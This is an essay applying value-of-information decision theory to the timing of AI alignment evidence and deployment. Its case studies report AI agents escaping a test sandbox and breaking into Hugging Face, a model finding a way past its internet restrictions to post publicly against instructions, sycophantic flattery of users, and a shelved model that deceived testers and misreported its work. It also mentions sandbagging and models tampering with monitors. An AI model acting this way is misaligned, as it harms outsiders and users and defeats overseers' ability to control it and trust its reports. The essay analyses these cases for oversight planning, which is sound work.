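# The value of information when evidence about an AI model's alignment arrives after the decision to deploy it

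## The decision, the evidence and the order in which they come

Companies that develop large AI models regularly finish training a model and approach its release date before anyone can show whether its alignment is sound. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including in new situations or when nobody is observing it. The company has some evidence from test results, experience with earlier models and its researchers' judgment. But the evidence that would settle the matter comes mostly from the model's later record, which hardly begins until people use the model, so the company has to decide before it sees most of that evidence. In decision theory, the value of information measures how much a decision-maker can expect to gain by learning something before a choice instead of after it.

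Training produces the model by adjusting a very large number of numerical parameters until the model predicts its training data well. Further rounds of training reward it for completing tasks and for behaving as the developer wants. Internal use, when the developer's staff apply the model to programming and research, often starts before release. Deployment opens the model to customers or the public. Any of these steps can be a commitment, which is a step whose effects nobody can fully undo. Early evidence about alignment arrives before the commitment it could inform and is usually weaker than late evidence, which arrives afterward.

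### Why decisive evidence tends to be late

Alignment methods have a track record only on models that already exist. A method may work on a weaker model partly because that model lacks certain abilities, such as carrying out a long plan or recognising that a situation is a test. A more capable successor may be able to do both. The developer learns how well the method works on such a model only after training one.

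Some failures are rare. If a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation out of a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of containing a case. If the public then has ten million conversations a day with the model, about ten cases occur every day. A bigger test helps, but users will still write prompts that the testers didn't think of.

Other failures, such as misusing a company's payment system or tampering with the software that monitors the model, can appear only when the model has access to those systems or to imitations of them. Developers build imitations for testing, and these catch some of the failures. But a model that can tell an imitation from the real system may behave well only in the test, which makes a good result hard to interpret. Real access would give clearer evidence, but the developer needs the evidence before deciding whether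 to grant that access.

How much this matters for a particular model is an empirical question. Ordinary testing finds many failures, and the developer can fix those or cancel the release. The difficult decision is whether to deploy a model that may still have failures the testing missed.

### What it is worth to know sooner

Booking a holiday has the same structure. Suppose a traveller must choose between a week on the coast and a week in a city. The coast is much better in sunshine but miserable in rain, while the city is tolerable in either. On the first morning the traveller knows the weather with certainty, but has already paid for the hotel. The value of knowing the weather before booking is the most that the traveller would have paid to learn it then. A forecast at that point would have been less reliable than the view from the window on the first morning, but more valuable for the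 booking decision, provided that it could have changed the traveller's choice.

The value of information is the expected gain from being able to choose after seeing a piece of evidence instead of before. A decision problem can be written as a sequence of choices and discoveries in the order they happen. The value of information is then the expected gain from moving a discovery from after a choice to before it, with its content unchanged.

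For a single decision-maker, the value of information cannot be negative, because anyone can ignore a piece of evidence and choose as if it had never come. The value is zero when no possible result would change the choice. For a decision-maker who maximises expected value, it cannot exceed the value of perfect information, which is the value of learning the truth before choosing.

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) worked out the mathematics of the value of information for a wide class of statistical problems, though they thought any given formula in the book had more likely than not already been published. To value an experiment before running it, the decision-maker works out the best act for each possible result and averages the values of those acts, weighting each by the probability of the result. The value of the information is this average minus the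 value of the best act available without the experiment. Raiffa and Schlaifer assume that the decision-maker can still choose what to do when the result arrives.

Howard (1966) explained the value of information through a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee. He was reacting against attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of information outside communications engineering. In Shannon's theory, the information in an event depends only on its probability, so losing all one's assets and eating whale steak for supper are equally informative if they are equally likely. Howard wanted a measure that also included what the events would cost or earn.

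In his example, a company is bidding for a contract. It doesn't know its cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. It wins if it bids below its rivals, and its profit is then its bid minus its cost. With no further information, the best bid is 1.25 and the expected profit is 27/96. Learning its own cost from the clairvoyant before bidding raises the expected profit only to 28/96, while learning the lowest rival bid instead doubles it to 54/96.

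Knowing the rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, although its range is only twice as wide. Howard explains that the company can do far more with it. A company that knows the rival bid can decide whether to take the contract, and can win it at the highest price that still beats the competition. Knowing the cost lets the company avoid a contract that would lose money, but doesn't help it win a good one. Both facts together are worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so in general one cannot value pieces of evidence separately and add up the results.

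Similarly, a test may greatly reduce uncertainty about how an AI model works and still have no value for the release decision, if the developer would release the model whatever the result.

Howard compared his imaginary clairvoyant to the Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine that engineers use as a benchmark for real ones. The most a decision-maker would pay for clairvoyance is an upper bound on the value of any actual experiment about the same unknown, and that bound is often much easier to calculate than the experiment's value.

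### A numerical example

Suppose the developer can either deploy the model or hold it back, and the model's alignment either works or fails. Deployment brings a gain G of 10 if alignment works and a loss L of 90 if it fails. Holding back brings 0 in both cases. Before seeing further evidence, the developer assigns failure a prior probability p of 8 percent.

The units are arbitrary and the numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them for a real model. The loss covers harm to everyone affected and need not be measured in money. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director choosing between an old drug and a new one, who could measure outcomes in patients cured and weigh the new drug's side effects against its cure rate. The method needs a common scale for gains, losses and whatever is given up to gather evidence.

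Using two options and two states is also a simplification, because alignment comes in degrees and a real developer could delay, restrict access or retrain. Raiffa and Schlaifer thought that people choose which options to compare by intuition, before any formal analysis. Two options are enough to show how the calculation works.

The expected value of deploying is the gain weighted by the probability that alignment works, minus the loss weighted by the probability that it fails:

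value of deploying = (1 − p) × G − p × L = G − p × (G + L)

Holding back is worth 0, so the two options are equally good when this expression equals zero. That happens at the break-even probability:

break-even probability = G / (G + L) = 10 / (10 + 90) = 10 percent

The developer does better in expectation by deploying if the probability of misalignment is below 10 percent, and by holding back if it is above. This threshold depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so the choice of unit does not matter. If the loss were 990 instead of 90, the threshold would fall to 1 percent.

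At a prior of 8 percent, the expected value of deploying is 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 90 = 2.0. Not deploying is worth 0, so the developer should deploy given what it knows now. Howard observed, about the bidding company in his example, that even the best strategy under uncertainty can end badly. The developer here has an 8 percent chance of losing 90 if it deploys.

Now suppose the clairvoyant calls before the release. There is a 92 percent chance that the clairvoyant says alignment works, in which case the developer deploys and gains 10. The other 8 percent of the time, the developer hears that alignment fails, holds the model back and gets 0. The expected value before the call is therefore 0.92 × 10 + 0.08 × 0 = 9.2.

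| | Alignment works (92%) | Alignment fails (8%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy now | 10 | −90 | 2.0 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose with the truth known | 10 (deploy) | 0 (hold back) | 9.2 |

The value of perfect information is 9.2 minus the 2.0 that the developer can already expect, or 7.2. Subtraction works because the developer maximises expected value. For a risk-averse developer, the value would be the fee that left it as well off with the clairvoyant as without.

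Raiffa and Schlaifer reach the same figure, 7.2, through opportunity loss, which they define as how far an act falls short of the best one available, given the truth. A developer that deploys has an opportunity loss of 0 if alignment works and 90 if it fails, or 7.2 on average. For a developer that holds back, the loss is 10 if alignment works and 0 if it fails, or 9.2 on average. Deploying is the better act because its average loss is smaller. That average is also the value of perfect information, because perfect information would remove the loss. All of this value comes from the 8 percent of cases where the clairvoyant's message stops a release, since after good news the developer would have deployed anyway.

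It would be easy to see 8 percent, note that it is under the 10 percent threshold, and conclude that further evidence has little to add. In fact perfect evidence would be worth more than three times as much as the deployment itself. The threshold tells the developer which way to lean if it must choose now. It says nothing about how much the developer would gain by knowing more, and that gain is largest when the choice is closest, as the same calculation for other priors shows:

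| Probability of failure | Value of deploying | Better choice now | Value with the truth known | Value of perfect information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.0 | deploy | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| 4% | 6.0 | deploy | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| 8% | 2.0 | deploy | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 0 | either | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 20% | −10.0 | hold back | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% | −40.0 | hold back | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Below the break-even probability, the developer would deploy without further evidence, so perfect information is worth p × L because the developer can avoid the loss if the model is misaligned. Above the break-even probability, the developer would hold the model back, so perfect information is worth (1 − p) × G because the developer can release the model if it is aligned. The two expressions are equal at the break-even probability of 10 percent, where the value peaks at 9.0.

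A larger loss does not always make evidence much more valuable. With a loss of 990 and the same 8 percent prior, deploying is worth 9.2 − 79.2 = −70, so the developer holds back even without a test. Perfect information is then worth 9.2, the expected gain from releasing the model only if it works. The loss is more than ten times as large as before, but the value of perfect information rises only from 7.2 to 9.2, because a developer that follows the calculation would not have deployed without that information.

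The results depend heavily on the prior. Raiffa and Schlaifer argued that whether to gather evidence, and how much, depends critically on the prior when the decision-maker has at most one chance to gather it or when each further round carries a substantial cost. In such problems, they said, the decision-maker cannot escape the responsibility of stating a prior. A developer that puts the prior at 1 percent would pay at most 0.9 for the best conceivable test of its model, while one that puts it at 8 percent would pay up to 7.2.

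The value of 7.2 also depends on the clairvoyant calling before the release. Suppose the call comes a week later, with the same message and the same certainty. The developer has already deployed the model, as it would have done without any call, and the expected value of that choice was 2.0. The message is worth nothing to the developer unless it can still avert part of the loss by withdrawing the model. An imperfect test could have captured some of the 7.2 if its results had arrived before the release date.

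## Setting out the dates: what is committed when, and what can be undone

To work out what a test is worth, a developer first has to list the commitments it expects to make. For each one, it records the date, what it will know by then, what evidence will come next, and what it could still undo if that evidence turned out badly. Most of this is clerical work, but the dates can matter more than the quality of the evidence, because even perfect evidence can't improve a decision that can no longer be changed.

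### Decision trees and influence diagrams

A decision tree shows choices and discoveries from left to right, in the order they happen. A square marks a point where the decision-maker chooses, and a circle marks a point where chance or the unknown truth settles what comes next. Each branch from a circle has a probability, and each path through the tree ends in a value. To solve the tree, one works from right to left, taking the probability-weighted average of the branches' values at each circle and keeping the branch with the highest value at each square.

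Without early evidence, the decision tree begins with a square, where the developer chooses whether to deploy or hold back. Deploying leads to a circle, with a 92 percent chance of gaining 10 and an 8 percent chance of losing 90. The circle averages 2.0 and holding back is worth 0, so the developer deploys. If the clairvoyant calls before the release, the tree begins with a circle, because the developer hears the message before choosing. Each of the two possible messages leads to its own square, and working backward gives the same 9.2 as before. Both trees have the same options, probabilities and payoffs, so the difference of 7.2 comes entirely from putting the circle before the square.

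Decision trees grow quickly as commitments are added. Suppose a developer faces five commitments in a row, each followed by a good or bad test result, and refusing any commitment ends the path. After the fifth result, alignment either works or fails. This tree has 95 end points. An influence diagram represents the same problem with twelve shapes: five rectangles for the choices, five ovals for the test results, one oval for alignment, and a diamond for the value of the outcome.

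The meaning of an arrow in an influence diagram depends on where it points. An arrow into an oval means that the probabilities there depend on whatever the arrow comes from, and an arrow into the diamond means that the payoff depends on it. An arrow into a rectangle means that the decision-maker knows whatever the arrow comes from when making that choice. Without an arrow from a piece of evidence to a choice, the decision-maker has to choose without seeing the evidence, however good it is. By convention, the decision-maker forgets nothing, so whatever informs one choice informs all later ones.

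In the example, one arrow runs from alignment to the test result, since a model with failing alignment is more likely to do badly on the test. Alignment and the deployment choice both have arrows to the value. There is no arrow from alignment to the choice, because nobody can observe alignment directly. An arrow runs from the test result to the choice only if the result arrives before the choice is made. The value of information is how much more the best plan is worth with that arrow than without it.

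The arrows in an influence diagram cannot form a loop. If a failure shows up only when people use the model, an arrow runs from the release to the evidence, so no arrow can run from the evidence back to the same release. The evidence can only inform later decisions, such as whether to withdraw the model or how to train its successor. A developer that wants evidence from use to inform a release has to split the release into several decisions with separate dates, so that what it learns from a small release can inform a bigger one.

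### The list of commitments

The table below lists the usual commitments for a large model. The order varies between projects, and developers may run several steps at once or stop partway. Testing has its own row because a test can also have effects outside the laboratory.

| Commitment | What the developer knows by then | What evidence comes next | What stopping can still undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
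| Starting or continuing a training run | The record of earlier models; for a run under way, the model's behaviour so far | Tests of the finished model | The developer can delete the model or lock it away, but the money, the time and any effects on outside systems remain |
| Testing the model with powerful tools | Results of simpler tests | What the model does when it has the means to do harm | The developer can end the test, but not reverse its effects on outsiders |
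| Internal use | Results of testing | Behaviour on long, real tasks, with staff watching | The developer can cut off access, but leaked data and published material stay out |
| Limited release | The record of internal use | Reactions and failures among a small number of users | The developer can withdraw the model before most people have met it |
| General release | The record of the limited release | Rare failures and effects on large numbers of people | The developer can replace the model, often within days, but not what it has already told people or done for them |
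| Publishing the weights | Everything above, if the developer took those steps | What other people do with their copies, as far as the developer hears of it | Almost nothing |

Anyone who has a model's weights, which are its numerical parameters, can run and alter the model without the developer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for delaying a downloadable model in July 2025, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). A developer that serves a model from its own computers can still switch it off.

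The words "or continuing" in the table's top row matter because a training run can last for weeks and the developer can stop it at any point, so each day of training is in effect another choice. On 20 September 2026 OpenAI found that an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using software, had got past restrictions on its internet access during training. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and resumed training on 1 October with no live internet access, as The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reported. The discovery came too late to affect the training already done, but in time for OpenAI to carry out the rest under different conditions.

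### Evidence that came after a general release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were then using. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what OpenAI knew before the release.

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the update's behaviour. The offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and those who received it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had been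 discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether the unease of a few experienced people was enough reason to stop an update with good scores. The company went ahead with the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About five days passed between the first users receiving the update and the last ones losing it.

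The decisive evidence came two or three days too late for the general release, but in time for every later update. OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch. Late evidence only partly explains the release, though. The people who decided knew about the testers' unease, so an influence diagram would have an arrow from that unease to the release decision, but they gave it too little weight. How much weight it deserved is hard to judge from a single case, since OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out well.

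The A/B test was a small release before the full one, which is the right way to get evidence from use in time to act on it. Its weakness was that it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just added to its training signals. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test.

### Evidence that came from internal use

OpenAI found another set of failures in an internal model before any customer had access to it. The model could work on a problem by itself for very long periods, and OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that limited internal use revealed unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. When the model met a technical restriction, it often kept looking for a way around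 it, whereas earlier models usually gave up.

In one case, OpenAI had the model compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest rules called for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing website, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that was supposed to keep it off the internet, then published its entry.

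After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. Then it replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The replay was a somewhat loose test, because OpenAI could not reconstruct the situations perfectly and the model did not necessarily try the same thing twice. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before the July post.

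The evidence came too late for the first period of internal use, but before the second period and any wider release. OpenAI presents the episode as a success for gradual access, which seems right as far as customers are concerned. But the model's entry had reached the public internet while the model was still in internal testing.

### A test that exposed outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agent activity came mainly from a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, according to an update to its original disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). A timeline that listed only release dates would therefore have omitted this model.

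OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates. In late May an internal team saw signs that an agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after agents had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It closed the gaps it knew about, and the tests were running again by 8 July. The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew of its own part. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company made the connection on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

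The late May observation came more than five weeks before the decision to resume testing, but the leaders of the July response did not know about the agents' message exchange or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as missing and failing to act on several warnings. An influence diagram would have no arrow from the May observation to the July decision, even though both took place inside the same company. A developer drawing up its calendar should date evidence by when it reaches the people making the decision, which can be much later than when someone at the company first noticed it.

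OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. It estimated that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate calls for some caution, because OpenAI made it after the investigation, when it knew what to look for.

OpenAI had deliberately left off several safeguards, including those it had just developed for its long-running model, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum cyber capability. In later experiments, it found that putting ChatGPT's normal software and instructions around a model could make attempts to compromise computer systems more than 100 times rarer in this kind of test. So the conditions that made the test informative about capability also made it more dangerous than ordinary use of the same model. A developer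 planning such a test has to weigh the possible harm to outsiders against the value of the evidence.

The evidence from the break-in came too late for the test itself but in time for OpenAI's next models. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and restarted its large training run only on 28 August. OpenAI also turned the incident into a new test, in which a model faces very hard tasks and can attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the incident, attempted such an attack in 56 percent of trials when it ran without its normal safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released on 3 September, never attempted one.

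### A model trained and then shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Internal testers had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor, and at times it failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

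The testers' results reached the people deciding on the release in time for them to change their plan, as early evidence should. But OpenAI had already trained the model and could not recover the computing time or the months of work. It did keep what it had learned. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reported that the company would look for the cause of the problem and continue to refine the underlying model, possibly for later versions of GPT-6.

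Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, fifty days after it shelved GPT-6.1. The release does not by itself prove that OpenAI had removed the faults, but the interval gives a rough idea of how long acting on the evidence delayed a launch.

| Case | When the evidence came | Late for | Early for |
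| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update | Testers' unease before 24 April 2025; clear evidence by 27 April | General release | Later updates |
| Long-running model | During internal use, some weeks before 20 July 2026 | The first period of internal use | Renewed internal use and any wider access |
| Hugging Face break-in | Signs in late May 2026; OpenAI's alert on 19 July | The test itself | Training restarted in August; the release of GPT-6 Astra |
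| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests before 28 September 2026 | Training | The planned October release; later versions of GPT-6 |

### Commitments before release

The GPT-4o case is the only one in which the important evidence came too late to inform a general release. A developer that treats release as its only commitment would count the evidence in the other three cases as early, or leave it out of the calculation. It would also test too late, because even a thorough evaluation in the last week before release cannot change what the model has already done during training, testing and internal use.

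Each commitment needs its own break-even probability of failure, since the gains and losses differ. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that internal use of a model brings a gain of 2 if alignment works and a loss of 8 if it fails. The break-even probability is then 2 / (2 + 8), or 20 percent. For release in the main example it is 10 percent, so a developer would accept a riskier model for its own staff than for the public. Now suppose the developer has overlooked possible harm to outsiders and the loss is really 38. The break-even probability for internal use falls to 2 / (2 + 38), or 5 percent. If the probability of failure is 8 percent, the developer should then not use the model internally, even though under the main example's numbers it would release the same model to the public.

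That result is quite possible, because staff may give a model access to sensitive systems that no customer could give it, and the developer may switch off safeguards that it would never switch off in a product. OpenAI applies different standards at different steps. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that development inside the company should be safe too, but that the bar is "extremely high" for models it ships to users. A higher bar for shipping makes sense if release carries a greater potential loss relative to its gain than internal development does. The Hugging Face case is a reason to check that assumption for each model.

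OpenAI now does some of its testing earlier. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among its new precautions, meaning that the evaluation can stop internal use from going ahead. In an influence diagram, this adds an arrow from an alignment test to the choice about internal use. Previously, the decisive evidence had come from internal use itself.

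Such a check will still miss things. In Astra's system card, the report on testing and safety published with the model, OpenAI concedes that if the model covertly underperformed in tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it" (quoted in Transformer, a publication about AI). The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes acted outside its permitted scope in simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. This does not show whether OpenAI's own check had missed the behaviour. Even an imperfect check can be worth having at this point, because internal use is the next commitment and almost all of the harm it could cause still lies ahead.

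### What withdrawal leaves in place

Developers can withdraw models quickly, but withdrawal did not fully restore the starting position in any of the four cases.

When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Not all of them will have used the faulty update in the few days it was live, and many who did will have asked it about recipes or spreadsheets. Some people, though, were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The rollback protected them from further bad answers, but it could not undo anything they had done because of an earlier one.

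The long-running model's contest entry is a milder example. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other participants had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries cited its method, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The entry disclosed only a useful technique, but closing it would have been just as ineffective if the model had published a password or a customer's records.

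After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted access to it. That stopped the prototype from doing anything more, but agents had already obtained some private data, and Hugging Face still had to investigate its own systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that by October, after a wider review of what its models had been doing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

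After withdrawing a model, the developer also knows more than it did at the start. OpenAI had tests for sycophancy, persistence on long tasks and attacks on surrounding systems after these episodes. The tests are valuable for later models, and a complete calculation would include that value. But they don't compensate the people who were harmed, who are often not the people who benefit from the next model.

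The mistake is easy to make when drawing a tree. Suppose the clairvoyant calls a week after the release, and the developer adds a square there with two branches, "keep" and "withdraw". The value of "withdraw" should be the part of the loss of 90 that has already happened by then, plus any loss from the withdrawal itself. But a withdrawn model looks much like one that was never released, so the developer copies the 0 from the "hold back" branch instead. Deploying now then appears to be worth 0.92 × 10 + 0.08 × 0 = 9.2, the same as if the call had come before the release. This tree wrongly implies that learning the truth late loses nothing and that there is no reason to pay for any test before deployment.

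## Pricing evidence that arrives after the decision

The decision tree with the copied 0 assumes that withdrawing a failed model undoes all of the harm. If withdrawal instead undoes none of it, late evidence is worth nothing to the deployment decision, however accurate it is. This follows in a few lines from a theorem that people usually cite as a reason to gather more evidence.

### Good's theorem and its condition

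In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility, which is expected value on whatever scale the decision-maker cares about. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper in which Hosiasson asked why we prefer probabilities based on a lot of data.

The proof makes exact the point that anyone can ignore a piece of evidence. Let a* be the act that looks best on present knowledge. Because a* stays available, the best act given any result is worth at least as much as a* given the same result. Averaging over all the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, gives:

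average value of the best act given each result ≥ average value of a* given each result = value of a* now

The equality on the right holds because a consistent decision-maker's present probabilities equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. For the developer with an 8 percent prior, a* is to deploy, and the value of deploying, averaged over good and bad news, is 2.0, the same as before any news.

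An irrevocable choice leaves a* as the only available act, so a* is the best act whatever the result. The two sides are then equal, and the evidence adds no value, however accurate it is.

The theorem therefore depends on being free to act on what one learns. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz, who holds that the theorem has counterexamples, describes Good's comparison as one between choosing an act now and learning the answer to a question before choosing among the same acts. A developer who can get the evidence only by using the model never faces that comparison, because withdrawing a model is not as good as having held it back. The theorem also assumes that getting the evidence has no downside, which rules out a test that ends with agents breaking into another company's systems.

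### What a chance to correct is worth

Let r be the recoverable share, the fraction of the loss that the developer can still avert when late evidence arrives. Suppose that the late evidence is perfect and that the developer withdraws the model whenever the evidence shows a failure. A failure then costs (1 − r) × L instead of L:

value of deploying = (1 − p) × G − p × (1 − r) × L

Late evidence raises the value of deploying by p × r × L. If half the loss is recoverable, the increase is 0.08 × 0.5 × 90 = 3.6, from 2.0 to 5.6. The same evidence would have been worth 7.2 before the release, so the delay reduces its value by 3.6.

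The break-even probability rises too, because a failure is now less expensive:

break-even probability = G / (G + (1 − r) × L) = 10 / (10 + 45) = 18.2 percent

| Recoverable share | Value of perfect late evidence | Value of deploying | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.2% |
| 0.75 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 30.8% |
| 1 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 100% |

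The bottom row shows the mistaken tree, which assumes full recovery. Under that assumption, a developer would lose nothing by releasing a model it was almost sure would fail.

The formula p × r × L applies only to a developer that would deploy even without late evidence. Suppose the prior is 15 percent. Without late evidence, deploying is worth −5, so the developer holds back and gets 0. With late evidence and r = 0.5, deploying is worth 10 − 0.15 × 55 = 1.75. The late evidence is worth 1.75, but the formula gives 6.75. At a prior of 20 percent, late evidence is worth nothing because the developer holds back either way.

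At 15 percent, then, the developer releases the model only because of the prospect of correction. If r is actually 0, the developer expects a gain of 1.75 from a release with an expected value of −5. Developers may be tempted to estimate r generously, since a high recoverable share makes almost any release look acceptable.

Operations researchers call this kind of problem a two-stage decision with recourse. George Dantzig described it in 1955. A planner fixes some quantities, such as how much to produce, before learning the demand, then makes the best adjustment still possible, perhaps buying extra stock at a higher price. A sensible planner considers the cost of these later adjustments when making the first choice. For the AI developer, the first choice is whether to release the model, and the recourse is to withdraw it.

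*The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility* (Merkhofer, 1977) examines how the value of information depends on what the decision-maker can still change. The upper limit is the value of perfect information with full flexibility, which is 7.2 in the example. The recoverable share determines how much of that value remains after release.

Flexibility and evidence are worth little without each other. At a prior of 8 percent, a developer that can withdraw its model within an hour will still leave it running if it never finds out that the model is failing. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model even if it finds out at once. With perfect late evidence, work that raises r from 0.5 to 0.75 is worth another 1.8, but the same work is worth nothing without late evidence.

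Correction also reduces the value of early evidence. When r is 0.5, learning the truth before release raises the developer's expected value from 5.6 to 9.2, a gain of 3.6, compared with 7.2 without correction. A developer that trusts its ability to withdraw a model will therefore spend less on testing it, and will have tested too little if that trust is misplaced.

### Alarms that are wrong or slow

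Late evidence is rarely perfect. Suppose that monitoring after release catches 80 percent of failing models and also raises an alarm about 5 percent of sound ones. Suppose, too, that withdrawing a sound model gives up half of its gain, because the other half has already come in. With half the loss recoverable, the calculation is:

loss averted = 0.08 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 90 = 2.88

gain given up = 0.92 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.23

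The monitoring is worth 2.65, compared with 3.6 for perfect late evidence. Most of the shortfall comes from the failures it misses. False alarms matter less because each one forfeits 5 units of gain, whereas a missed failure leads to a loss of 45. The developer should act on an alarm as long as the system goes off for fewer than about 63 percent of sound models. Few companies would tolerate a rate near that, partly because of effects the example leaves out, such as customers leaving after a needless withdrawal and staff no longer taking alarms seriously.

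The recoverable share also shrinks while the model is in use, and how fast it shrinks depends on the kind of harm. Compare a loss that builds up evenly over ten weeks with one where half of whatever remains is gone every week:

| Weeks from release to withdrawal | Value of late evidence, even loss over ten weeks | Value of late evidence, remaining loss halves weekly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
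| 1 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.03 |

With the even loss, a developer could reasonably spend a week checking whether an alarm is genuine, but with the fast one, that week would halve the alarm's value. When a password leaks or a set of weights is published, almost the whole loss may happen at once.

The time in the table runs until the withdrawal is complete, so it includes the developer's deliberation. Users had the sycophantic GPT-4o for roughly five days, about two of which came after OpenAI could see that something was wrong.

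### When the means of correction fails too

Eliezer Yudkowsky’s *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) describes the loss of the Viking 1 lander. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.) Nobody could repair the lander once it was on Mars, so its builders made it able to receive new software by radio. In November 1982, after six years on the surface, its battery was wearing out, and controllers sent an update to protect it. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

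Yudkowsky argues that being able to send corrections to a distant machine does not make it accessible, because an error can destroy the channel that carries them. The same problem applies to r, the recoverable share of a model's loss. A developer might estimate r from ordinary faults, in which monitoring and the off switch still work. But a misaligned model with access to the monitoring software may tamper with it, and one with access to the internet may copy itself elsewhere. The most harmful failures could well disable correction too.

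Averaging over failures then gives the wrong r. Suppose nine failures in ten each cause a loss of 50, half of it recoverable, and the tenth causes a loss of 450, none of it recoverable. The average loss is still 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 450 = 90. A developer that weights every failure equally will put r near 0.5. But correction averts only 0.9 × 0.5 × 50 = 22.5 of the 90, so r should be 0.25, and late evidence is worth 1.8 rather than the 3.6 that r = 0.5 would give.

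A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recast his examples as a problem in control theory, in which operators lose a system if it drifts off course faster than they can correct it. Viking 1's operators lost all ability to correct it in a moment. Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993 just before it was due to enter orbit, probably exploded because propellant vapour had collected in its pipes during eleven months of flight without any sensor detecting it. Late evidence has no value if the recoverable share is zero, as it was for Viking 1, or if monitoring misses the problem, as it did on Mars Observer.

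### What late evidence is worth to the next model

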